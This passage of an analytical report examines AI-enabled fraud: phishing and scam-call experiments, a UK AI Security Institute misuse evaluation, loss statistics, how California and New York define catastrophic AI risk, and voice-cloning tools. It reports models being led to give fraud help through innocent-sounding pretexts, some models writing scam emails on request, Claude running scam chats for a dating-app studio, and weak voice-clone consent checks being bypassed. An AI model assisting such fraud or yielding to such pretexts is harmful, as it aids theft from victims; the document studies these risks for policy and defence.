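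In another 2024 experiment, researchers in Lisbon had an AI call 240 volunteers playing employees of a fictional company. About half revealed information they were supposed to protect, as did about a third of those given the clearest warnings about phone scams. The set-up resembles the Clorox calls more closely than any email trial does. However, the secrets were invented, which gave the volunteers less reason to be careful, and no human caller made the same requests for comparison. Neither experiment tested how much it helps to clone the voice of someone the victim knows.

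### What models tell a would-be fraudster

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests. The tests, which involve no victims, measure how much useful information a model gives to someone planning a crime. They cover three crimes (romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft), each with versions for three kinds of adversary: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised technical group.

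The institute calls the tests "long-form tasks" because each consists of twelve requests, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities, dealing with the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. In one version the user admits to planning a crime, and in the other the user gives an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security.

Another AI model gave every answer two scores from 1 to 6, one for actionability (how ready the answer is to use) and one for information access (how far it goes beyond what a web search would provide). A refusal scores 1 and generic information scores 2. An answer scores 4 if it contains ready-to-use material, or the kind of detailed guidance normally found only in specialist communities. The highest scores require tools that could automate much of the work, or new insights.

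| Share of answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Scored 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Scored 4 or more, "uncensored" models only | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The institute tested 14 models, including two "uncensored" ones that had been retrained to remove their safety guardrails. One of these, a small version of Meta's Llama, had the highest average score for actionability. Giving an innocent reason for a request raised average scores by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access.

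UK AISI concludes that current text models give limited practical help with fraud, and that safety training matters more than a model's capability. It also says in its summary that the most useful answers came "almost entirely" from open models with weakened or missing guardrails. The paper's figures don't support this for the two uncensored models. If all 14 models had supplied equal numbers of answers, those two would have produced only about 57% of the ready-to-use material. Their actual share must be lower, because the institute collected more answers from several of the other models by running them at more than one reasoning setting.

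The low scores reflect both a model's ability to help and whether it refuses. A refusal scores 1 however capable the model is, so the results measure how well the safeguards withstood fairly simple attempts to get round them, not how much a capable model could help a criminal who defeated its safeguards.

The kind of adversary made little difference to the answers. No real people used the advice, so this doesn't show that beginners and organised groups would gain equally from it. A beginner might learn a great deal from an answer that an experienced fraudster would find obvious.

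Heiding and Lermen's results on safeguards are less reassuring. They asked six models for scam messages aimed at older people, using four kinds of request. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more kinds of request. The two results are compatible, because a model that easily writes a short scam email can still give poor advice on avoiding detection. Heiding and Lermen counted any phishing message as a success, while the institute asked for help with a whole crime and scored how useful the help was.

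The institute's tests also leave out cases in which the criminal wants the model to do work rather than give advice. The studio behind the dating apps that Anthropic investigated already had a business plan and used Claude to hold thousands of conversations. A test of how well a model explains romance scams would not measure how useful it is for holding those conversations.

### The cost of each victim

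AI can increase the total harm from phishing even if its messages are no more convincing than a person's, because it makes each email cheaper to produce. For the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues assumed that an expert spends 30 minutes on each email, and that the AI system needs one minute of human work plus a few cents of computing. At $5.47 an hour, their estimate of the average wage in Russia, the expert's email costs $2.75 and the AI's costs $0.14. They also assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136. The table applies these figures to a criminal with $1,000 to spend.

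| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 364 | 7,084 |
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Clicks | 197 | 3,811 |
| Victims who pay | 4.6 | 90 |
| Total losses | $630 | $12,200 |
| Cost to the criminal per paying victim | $215 | $11 |

The AI succeeds slightly less often than the expert but causes about 19 times the losses. It also makes the crime profitable, whereas the expert spends $215 to steal $136.

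AI would still get more clicks for the same money even if its emails were much less convincing than a human expert's. At the click rates from the test on 7,700 people, 24.2% for human personalisation and 10.0% for AI, the same $1,000 would buy 88 clicks from the human expert's emails and 708 from the AI's, about eight times as many.

Several of these assumptions are weak. The 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing, because the researchers found no credible figure for crime. The calculation ignores the work of turning a click into a payment. It also leaves out the roughly $16,000 cost of building the system, which the researchers estimate a criminal would recover after targeting about 10,200 people. They say AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but under their assumptions the human expert makes a profit only when paid Russian wages and at the highest of three conversion rates.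 In their other cases the expert loses money, so AI's profit can't be expressed as a multiple of the expert's.

The figure of 30 minutes per email is the most doubtful. In the trial, the expert wrote a single email that went to everyone in the group. If that email took 30 minutes and reached about 25 people, it took little more than a minute per person and so cost roughly as little per person as the AI's emails. The AI therefore has a cost advantage only when the targets differ too much for one email to suit them all. The researchers make the same point about larger audiences.

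A criminal could also skip personalisation and send generic emails, which cost almost nothing. Whether AI is worth using then depends on how many people the criminal can email. At the average click rates, the 3,310 people with public information in the university test would produce about 129 clicks if sent generic emails and 331 if sent personalised ones. At the $0.03 per email that Czybik and colleagues report, each additional click would cost about 49 cents. Under the assumptions above, a click is worth about $3.20 to the criminal, so personalisation would be profitable. A criminal with millions of addresses might do just as well by sending the generic email to more people.

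### Defences, older tools and real losses

Most of the experiments provide little evidence about the defences that can stop a phishing message from causing a loss. In the 2024 trial, the researchers edited the control email until it passed spam filters, because the original spam did not get through. A criminal's message has to get past the same filters, and possibly AI detectors too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that the detector is safe to use, because a detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

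Long scams are harder to detect from the text. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three common content filters, none of which correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of conversations about tax scams, which contain obvious threats, but the romance conversations were friendly until the end. These filters only check what people write, and platforms and banks can do more than that. A retired doctor of 85, who clicked on one of the AI-written emails in the test on older volunteers, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

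The experiments also use the wrong baseline for some decisions. A control group that receives old spam shows how much AI would help criminals who had none, but criminals already have AI. If scam workers already use ChatGPT every day, a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it would add to their current tools. None of the human trials of email or conversation measured that.

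The models in these studies are also no longer recent. The romance trial used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest models in the institute's fraud tests came out in 2025. Later models can probably search for personal information more reliably and keep track of longer conversations, which would help with the tasks where the AI did worse than people. But they may also refuse more often, so without testing we don't know whether they would help criminals more or less.

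No experiment measured what criminals stole, and victims rarely know which parts of a conversation a model wrote. The closest substitute would be to match an AI developer's records of banned scam accounts with the bank reports of the people those accounts contacted. This could show how much victims lost to scams that used AI, but it would miss scams that nobody detected.

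## Whether many small losses can amount to a catastrophe

Police and consumer agencies publish yearly totals of the losses victims report, whereas experiments can't measure real losses. If losses from separate victims can be counted together, these totals exceed some of the thresholds that laws and developers use to define a catastrophe. Counting them together is difficult under California's and New York's laws, which count only the damage from a single incident.

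### What victims reported in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Cyber-enabled fraud accounted for over $17.7 billion of those losses across about 453,000 complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is an average of about $39,000 per complaint, which is small only compared with the losses from a national disaster.

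The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that people reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from over $12 billion in 2024. Adding these losses to the FBI's total would count some victims twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints that the FBI passes on.

The FBI applies its AI label to $893 million in losses, or about 4% of all reported losses. The share varies by type of crime. The table combines the AI figures from PPC Land with the totals for each crime from IC3, the FBI's complaint center.

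| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

These shares mostly reflect what victims noticed. Someone who sees a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment may well suspect AI, but a clerk who receives a well-written email has no reason to. The true share of scams that involve AI could be many times higher, especially if workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT every day, as insiders have said.

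Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not show how much AI had added to the losses. A scammer who uses a chatbot to correct his grammar might have stolen the same amount without it. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to estimate what the same criminals would have stolen with older tools, and no official statistics include such an estimate.

Figures from other countries are hard to compare with the American ones. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, counted £1.17 billion stolen through fraud in 2024, including about £450 million that victims were tricked into sending. It collects its data from banks, so it misses fewer cases that victims are too embarrassed to report, but its total also includes fraud with stolen cards. Legis1 puts worldwide losses at $442 billion in 2025. That number matches an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveyed people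 in 42 countries about their losses. A few very large answers can greatly change the total in such a survey.

### How much goes unreported

The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) adjusts for underreporting by dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report. If 2% of victims report, for example, $154 million in reported losses implies $7.7 billion in total losses.

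The right reporting rate for large losses is hard to choose. The FTC's rates come from a study of nine of its legal cases that compared the companies' customers with the people who had complained. About 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the money reported lost. The FTC therefore made two estimates for 2024. For the high one, it applied the 6.7% rate to all losses of $1,000 or more, and for the low one, it assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it.

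| Loss per person | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | $176 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

The two totals differ only because of an untested assumption about how often people report large losses. The low total is surely an underestimate, since some people who lose their savings tell nobody. The high total could be far too high, because someone who has lost $200,000 has much more reason to call the police than someone who has lost $1,500.

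The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the group appears to have used the same multiplier for each. Such a multiplier corrects for victims who didn't report, but not for those who reported a scam without realising that it involved AI. Bagdoyan (2026) testified for the US Government Accountability Office that the federal government has neither an overall estimate of scam losses nor a common definition of a scam.

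### The $40 billion forecast

Articles about AI fraud often repeat a forecast that it will cost the United States $40 billion a year by 2027. The forecast comes from a May 2024 article by Deloitte, a consulting firm that advises banks. Official bodies also cite the article, including the Philadelphia Fed in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise*.

Deloitte started with the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics. Its staff used past trends and their own judgement to score each type for how much generative AI might increase it, and then to assume a growth rate for each under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The article doesn't include the scores or growth rates, so readers can't check them. Deloitte's estimate is "as much as" $40 billion, but people who repeat the number tend to leave out "as much as".

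The larger problem is that Deloitte's $40 billion forecast is better read as a prediction of total reported losses in a world where criminals use AI than as a prediction of losses due to AI. It starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, which is almost the FBI's total for all internet crime that year ($12.5 billion), and AI can't have caused nearly all of those losses.

Read that way, the forecast has been quite accurate so far. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year would take losses from $12.3 billion to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI reported $20.9 billion. The same rate gives about $37 billion in 2027, so the headline number seems to be rounded up. If losses keep growing at last year's 26%, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027.

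However, this success is weak evidence about AI's effect. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* puts reported losses in 2015 at $1 billion, so they grew by more than 35% a year until 2023, mostly before criminals had chatbots. Deloitte's forecast would have looked reasonable even without generative AI.

### What California and New York count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical,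 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The crimes include "theft, including theft by false pretense", which means getting someone to hand over property by lying to them, as most scams do. California's legislators thus put fraud in a law on catastrophic AI risk and listed it separately from cyberattacks.

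But the conditions exclude nearly all the AI-enabled fraud that developers have reported so far. The law covers a model that helps a person with weapons, but for theft it covers only what the model does itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A scam compound whose workers use a chatbot to translate their messages therefore falls outside the definition, however much it steals. The dating apps that Anthropic investigated come closer to meeting it, since Claude held thousands of conversations by itself, but the studio wrote its instructions and hired people for the video calls. The law's wording doesn't settle whether a criminal who starts an automated scam and occasionally checks how much it has made is providing meaningful supervision.

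The words "single incident" matter just as much. An earlier draft covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A fraud against many people is a scheme in the ordinary legal sense, so that draft would have let a court add up the losses easily. The final law keeps only "incident". A developer could argue that legislators chose the narrower term deliberately, although they may have had other reasons for shortening the sentence.

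New York's RAISE Act originally set out a "critical harm", also with a $1 billion threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act replaces this with "catastrophic risk" and specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White quote the new definition, which follows California's almost word for word. Both states therefore leave the same question open, and an interpretation in one would probably influence the other.

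The EU Code of Practice sets no monetary threshold and has no single-incident rule. It treats a risk's reach and speed, and how hard its effects are to reverse, as signs that the risk may be systemic. Because reach concerns how many people a model affects, it is a reason to add up separate losses. But under the Code, companies set their own limits for acceptable risk and can adopt a stricter rule than the Code's. OpenAI's compliance document, for example, includes the single-incident rule.

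### A million victims and $2 billion

Suppose an AI system runs a scam for a year without supervision and takes $2,000 from each of a million people, for a total of $2 billion. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on the rule used to define one.

| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion from a single incident, with each theft as an incident | $2,000 | Far below the limit, by a factor of 500,000 |
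| More than $1 billion from a single incident, with the campaign as one incident | $2 billion | Twice the limit |
| More than $1 billion in a year | $2 billion | Twice the limit |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars, taking $200 billion as the minimum | $2 billion | 1% of the limit |

At $2,000 each, the scam would need 100 million victims, close to a third of the US population, to reach $200 billion, so no single scam is likely to get there. But AI might add that much to fraud losses worldwide. If scams really cost $442 billion a year, an increase of about 45% would be enough, though no single model or developer would be responsible for all of it.

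A yearly limit of $1 billion across all models has the opposite problem. Losses that the FBI labels as AI-related would pass it if they grew by only 12%, and the Consumer Federation's estimate is already above it. A yearly limit would be more useful if it applied to each developer's models separately, but then someone would have to find out which model each scammer had used.

### One campaign or a million thefts

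Insurers have argued about a similar question for decades, because many policies cap the payout for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the two planes were two occurrences, while its insurers said they were one, with about $3.5 billion at stake. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence under policies that defined the term to include a series of similar causes, and another jury found two under policies that didn't define it. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't explain what an incident is, so a court could treat many small losses as one incident or as many.

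The case for calling the scam one incident is strongest if one person started it, the same system carried it out, and the thefts happened close together. Reinsurers often group losses by time, for example by treating all the damage a hurricane does within 72 hours as one event. The scam in the example takes about $16 million in 72 hours. To take $1 billion in that time, it would have to defraud half a million people. A scam that large and fast is roughly the sudden, automated fraud that Meta's framework seems intended to cover, and it could reasonably be called a single incident.

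The case is much weaker if many unconnected criminals use the same model. If 500 gangs each took $2,000 from each of 2,000 people, each gang would steal $4 million and the total would still be $2 billion. The victims would be no better off than if one system had robbed them all, but few people would call the 500 gangs' thefts a single incident. The law would also exclude these scams because the gangs would be supervising them.

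Fraud against companies has a better chance of reaching the limit because each loss can be larger. Deloitte describes a firm in Hong Kong that lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with faked colleagues. An automated campaign would need only 40 successes of that size to take $1 billion. A court might also find it easier to treat 40 linked thefts as one incident than to treat a million that way.

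### Reasons to add the losses together

The simplest argument for adding up small losses is that harm spread across many people is still harm. If a company's loss of $2 billion counts as a catastrophe, it seems arbitrary to ignore the same total lost from many people's savings.

Economists often assume that a loss hurts more when it is a larger share of a person's wealth. One common measure of welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, so a person with wealth W who loses L is worse off by ln(W) − ln(W − L). The table compares three ways of dividing a $2 billion loss among people who each start with $20,000.

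| Who bears the $2 billion | Loss per person | Welfare lost per person | Total welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, such as indirect shareholders of a hacked company | $20 | 0.001 | About 100,000 |
| A million scam victims | $2,000 | 0.105 | About 105,000 |
| About 111,000 scam victims | $18,000 | 2.30 | About 256,000 |

On these assumptions, the million small thefts do about as much harm as a corporate loss spread among shareholders, and scams that take nearly everything do about two and a half times as much. Actual fraud is more like the bottom row than one might expect, because large losses make up most of the money. Of the people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, the 13% who lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93% of the money. Among people over sixty, losses above $100,000 made up 5% of the reports and 68% of the money lost. A limit in dollars therefore probably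 understates the harm done by scams that take nearly everything, compared with an attack that loses a large company the same amount.

Some philosophers doubt that small harms add up in this way. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks one should free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to his pain. A developer could similarly argue that no number of $20 thefts should take reviewers away from a risk of mass death. But this is a weak reason to ignore the theft of life savings, which gravely harms each victim.

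A common cause is another reason to count the losses together. Takata's exploding airbags killed people in crashes years apart, but American regulators treated the deaths as related because the same part was defective, and the remedy was to recall it. Similarly, if one model makes a million scams possible, its developer is the one party that could prevent many of them with a single change.

The comparison isn't perfect, because an airbag can hurt people without a criminal misusing it, and criminals can switch to another model. The developer should also be held responsible only for the losses its model adds. If the scammers in the example would have stolen $1.5 billion with older tools, the model added $500 million, which is below the $1 billion limit even when every victim's losses are included.

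Widespread fraud can also harm people who never lose any money. If enough calls are fake, people stop answering real ones. The FTC phones older people who seem to be in the middle of a scam and urges them to stop paying, but scammers also pose as FTC staff and tell people to move their savings somewhere "safe". As these impostors become more successful, people have less reason to believe a genuine warning. This harm depends on how common fraud is overall, so examining each theft separately would miss it. It is also speculative, as neither the FBI nor the FTC puts a value on lost trust.

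### Reasons to keep them separate

Fraud mostly moves money from one person to another, while an attack that shuts down a factory destroys production that nobody gets back. Fraud therefore reduces society's total wealth by much less than its victims lose, while the factory attack reduces it by the full loss. This difference tends to be obscured in official loss figures. The FBI recorded over $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, about 1/550 of its figure for fraud, but its ransomware figures generally leave out lost business and repairs. MGM alone estimated that the attack on it cost about $100 million in earnings.

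The argument that fraud only transfers money has limits. Few people think a scammer's gain makes up for a victim's loss, and the criminals may spend the money on expanding their business. California's law counts "loss of" property as well as damage to it, so a transfer can qualify.

Another objection is that victims can get some money back, but so far recovery is too rare to make much difference to whether the losses are catastrophic. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%. That was only about 3% of all reported losses, because the team handled just 3,900 incidents. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers in its 2025 financial year, about 2% of the losses in its database for the calendar year. Recovery is particularly difficult with cryptocurrency, which featured in complaints worth $11.4 billion, more than half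 of the FBI's total.

The strongest objection is probably that slow losses leave time to respond, which is the reasoning behind Meta's and OpenAI's criteria. The scam in the example takes about $5.5 million a day. If banks learn to block it after three months, it will have taken about $500 million and never reach the limit. Separate thefts are also less likely to set off further failures, since one household's loss doesn't cut off its neighbours' electricity.

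The record so far only partly supports this objection. Banks, platforms and police have had years to adapt to online fraud, but losses reported to the FTC have risen every year since 2020, by nearly 430% in all. Some of the rise may come from more people reporting, and losses might have grown faster without better defences. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that defenders will catch up in time once a model makes scams cheaper.

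### Deaths and forced labour

These laws also cover harms other than financial loss. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries could in principle apply to a scam if enough of its victims killed themselves. In a campaign with a million victims, 51 suicides would be about one in 20,000. A scam could therefore meet the threshold for deaths without meeting the financial one, but only if the deaths arose from a single incident.

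Some evidence suggests that the danger is real. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. PPC Land reports that agents notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and referred 38 victims for suicide intervention. If all 38 were among those notified that year, they made up about 1% of the group. However, these were referrals, not deaths, and the victims had often lost far more than $2,000. It would also be very hard to establish how much an AI model contributed to any particular suicide.

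A total of victims' losses also leaves out the people whom criminals force to run the scams. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. The UN's estimates of the number of these workers in Myanmar and Cambodia alone add up to more than 200,000. They may be harmed more than most of the people they defraud.

AI could reduce or increase the harm done by scam compounds that use forced labour. If a model doubles the number of victims each worker can handle, a compound could release half its workers and steal as much as before, or keep them all and steal twice as much. Cheap automation might eventually make forced labour unprofitable, which would help the workers but not the people they would have defrauded. This had not happened when Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam insiders.

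## Voice-cloning and deepfake tools that frontier frameworks do not reach

Even if many small losses can add up to a catastrophe, the laws and company policies on catastrophic risk cover only some AI models. These rules are meant for the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually identify by how much computation went into training them. A criminal who wants to sound like a finance director or a grandchild may depend more on a small speech model that none of these rules cover.

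### Too small and too narrow

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer does. California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and is aimed mainly at developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set the EU's lowest threshold, for general-purpose models of any kind, at 10^23 operations and apply it to models that can generate language as text or audio, or make images or video from text.

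A good speech model can fall far below all three compute thresholds. In May 2025, the voice company Resemble AI released Chatterbox, a free voice-cloning model with about 500 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained on about 500,000 hours of speech. If the model divides speech into 25 units a second, that is 45 billion units. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each unit, so one pass through the data needs about 1.35 × 10^20 operations. The EU's lowest threshold is about 740 times that number, and California's is about 740,000 times.

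Lowering the EU's training-compute thresholds wouldn't be enough to cover voice-cloning and deepfake tools, because a model must also be general-purpose. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude models trained only to generate speech from text. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that a model with a narrow enough purpose is excluded even if its training compute exceeds the threshold. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, thought the passage on narrow models was probably the most important part of the guidelines.

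These limits make sense for most of the risks that frontier frameworks cover. The amount of training a model has received is a rough guide to how many abilities it has, and planning an intrusion or designing a weapon takes many, while imitating a voice takes only one. Rules written for frontier models would also be a heavy burden on small companies that use synthetic speech to dub films or narrate books.

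### From a short recording to a voice

Older speech software needed hours of recordings of the person it was meant to imitate. Current systems learn how people speak in general from thousands of other speakers, so they need a new recording only to learn what is distinctive about one person. A common design has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the recording into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that captures features such as pitch and timbre. Developers train it to produce similar numbers for two recordings of the same person and different numbers for different people.
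2. A speech generator combines this list with a text and predicts how the person would sound saying it.
3. A final component turns the prediction into audio.

Some newer voice-cloning systems treat a recording of someone's voice as the beginning of a longer one and continue it with new words, much as a language model continues a text. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that their VALL-E system could do this with three seconds of speech.

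A related method, voice conversion, changes how a speaker sounds but keeps the words, so a scammer using it still has to do the talking. Face-swapping software puts another person's face on whoever is in front of the camera. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, describes models that do both in real time, so that a scammer can respond to the victim.

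These tools are also cheap. NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* reports that, of six products Consumer Reports tested in 2025, four were free, one charged $1, and one charged $5 for a custom voice. Family members often post enough speech on social media for a scammer to copy.

### The video call at Arup

In the best-known deepfake fraud, the Hong Kong case that Deloitte cites, the British engineering company Arup lost about $25 million. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the fraud began in January 2024 with a phishing email to an employee. The sender posed as the chief financial officer in Britain and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions.

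The employee was suspicious at first, but the people on the call looked and sounded like his colleagues. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, he recalls that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reports that a week passed between the first contact and the company's own inquiries, and that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

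A senior police officer said that everyone else on the employee's video call was an impersonation (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The police believe that the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance, using public video and audio of the people they imitated, which would mean the employee never had a conversation with a deepfake.

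It is less clear how much of the video was fake. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quotes the same officer as believing the fraudster downloaded existing videos and used AI to add fake voices. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters used both fake voices and fake images. The Standard also mentions one-to-one video calls with staff, which would be harder to fake with a recording. The police were still investigating in June 2024.

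The case is therefore good evidence that a faked meeting can support a large fraud, but not that a live deepfake can stay convincing when questioned. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), he says the attempt took about 45 minutes and the result wasn't particularly convincing.

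Greig also says that the criminals did not compromise any of Arup's systems. He calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and doesn't consider it a cyberattack in the purest sense. It falls outside a cyber category limited to unauthorised access, as a false invoice would.

Hong Kong police recorded only two other deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. In one, a trading company employee lost nearly HK$4 million after an almost 30-minute video conference with a fake boss. In the other, a gang allegedly used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. The loan fraud is closer to cyber offense, because the software had to get past lenders' identity checks.

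### Six products and their consent checks

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio and examined how each company checked that the speaker had consented.

| Product | Consent check | Cost of a custom voice |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticking a box or a similar declaration | $5 |
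| Speechify | The same | Free |
| PlayHT | The same | Free |
| Lovo | The same | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording a set phrase live | $1 |
| Descript | Recording a consent statement | Free |

The researchers easily cloned a voice with each of the first four products. NBC News reports that the researchers also got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's check was the hardest to defeat, but a fraudster could clone the voice with a service that has weaker checks and have that clone read Descript's consent statement. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes even Descript's check as easy to bypass.

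Descript was also one of four companies that asked for only a name or an email address, so it could tell the police little about a customer who misused its tool. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details, which would help investigators unless the card was stolen. It also recommends blocking phrases that are common in scams and adding a hidden watermark to generated audio, which could help an investigator who has a recording.

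The test was small and relied partly on what the companies said about themselves, and some didn't respond, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. The results are from early 2025, and the companies could have changed their checks since. The test also doesn't show how often criminals use these services. According to The Record, the UN's crime office found more than ten sellers on Telegram in 2024 who offered deepfake software specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. Better consent checks at mainstream companies would not affect those sellers, or people who run a free model on their own computers.

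### How OpenAI handled its own voice cloning

OpenAI has been more cautious with voice cloning than most of the companies in the test. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, noting that this "small model" could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. It gave access only to selected partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also added a watermark and encouraged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. A year later it had not released Voice Engine widely.

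Large general models can imitate voices too. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, that the model had occasionally spoken in a voice resembling the user's during testing. The company named fraud through impersonation as one danger of this ability, so it restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice departs from them. OpenAI said the classifier caught every meaningful departure in its internal tests.

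OpenAI handled the risk of voice cloning with GPT-4o outside the categories of its Preparedness Framework. It rated the model's text as medium risk for persuasion and its voice as low risk, but those ratings concerned whether the model could change people's opinions. The framework had no threshold for the ability to sound like a particular person. A frontier framework can therefore miss voice cloning even when the model is large enough to be covered.

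### Rules on calls, recordings and payments

Other rules apply regardless of model size. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. A month earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Brookman says the people responsible had used ElevenLabs. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The February ruling has carried less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of that law. The consent requirement is also unlikely to deter scammers, who are already willing to commit fraud.

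The FTC has gone further towards regulating the tools. Its rules have banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies since April 2024. It also proposed banning the impersonation of private individuals, and holding companies liable for supplying a product they knew, or had reason to know, customers would use for illegal impersonation. The liability proposal could have affected a company that cloned voices without checking for consent. But the FTC had not finished the rule by March 2025, when Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) urged it to do so.

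Existing law might be enough in some cases. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that products with minimal safeguards may violate consumer protection law. The FTC took a similar view of Rytr, a writing service that customers could use to generate fake reviews, but it withdrew its order against the company in December 2025. The withdrawal makes a case against a voice-cloning company seem less likely for now.

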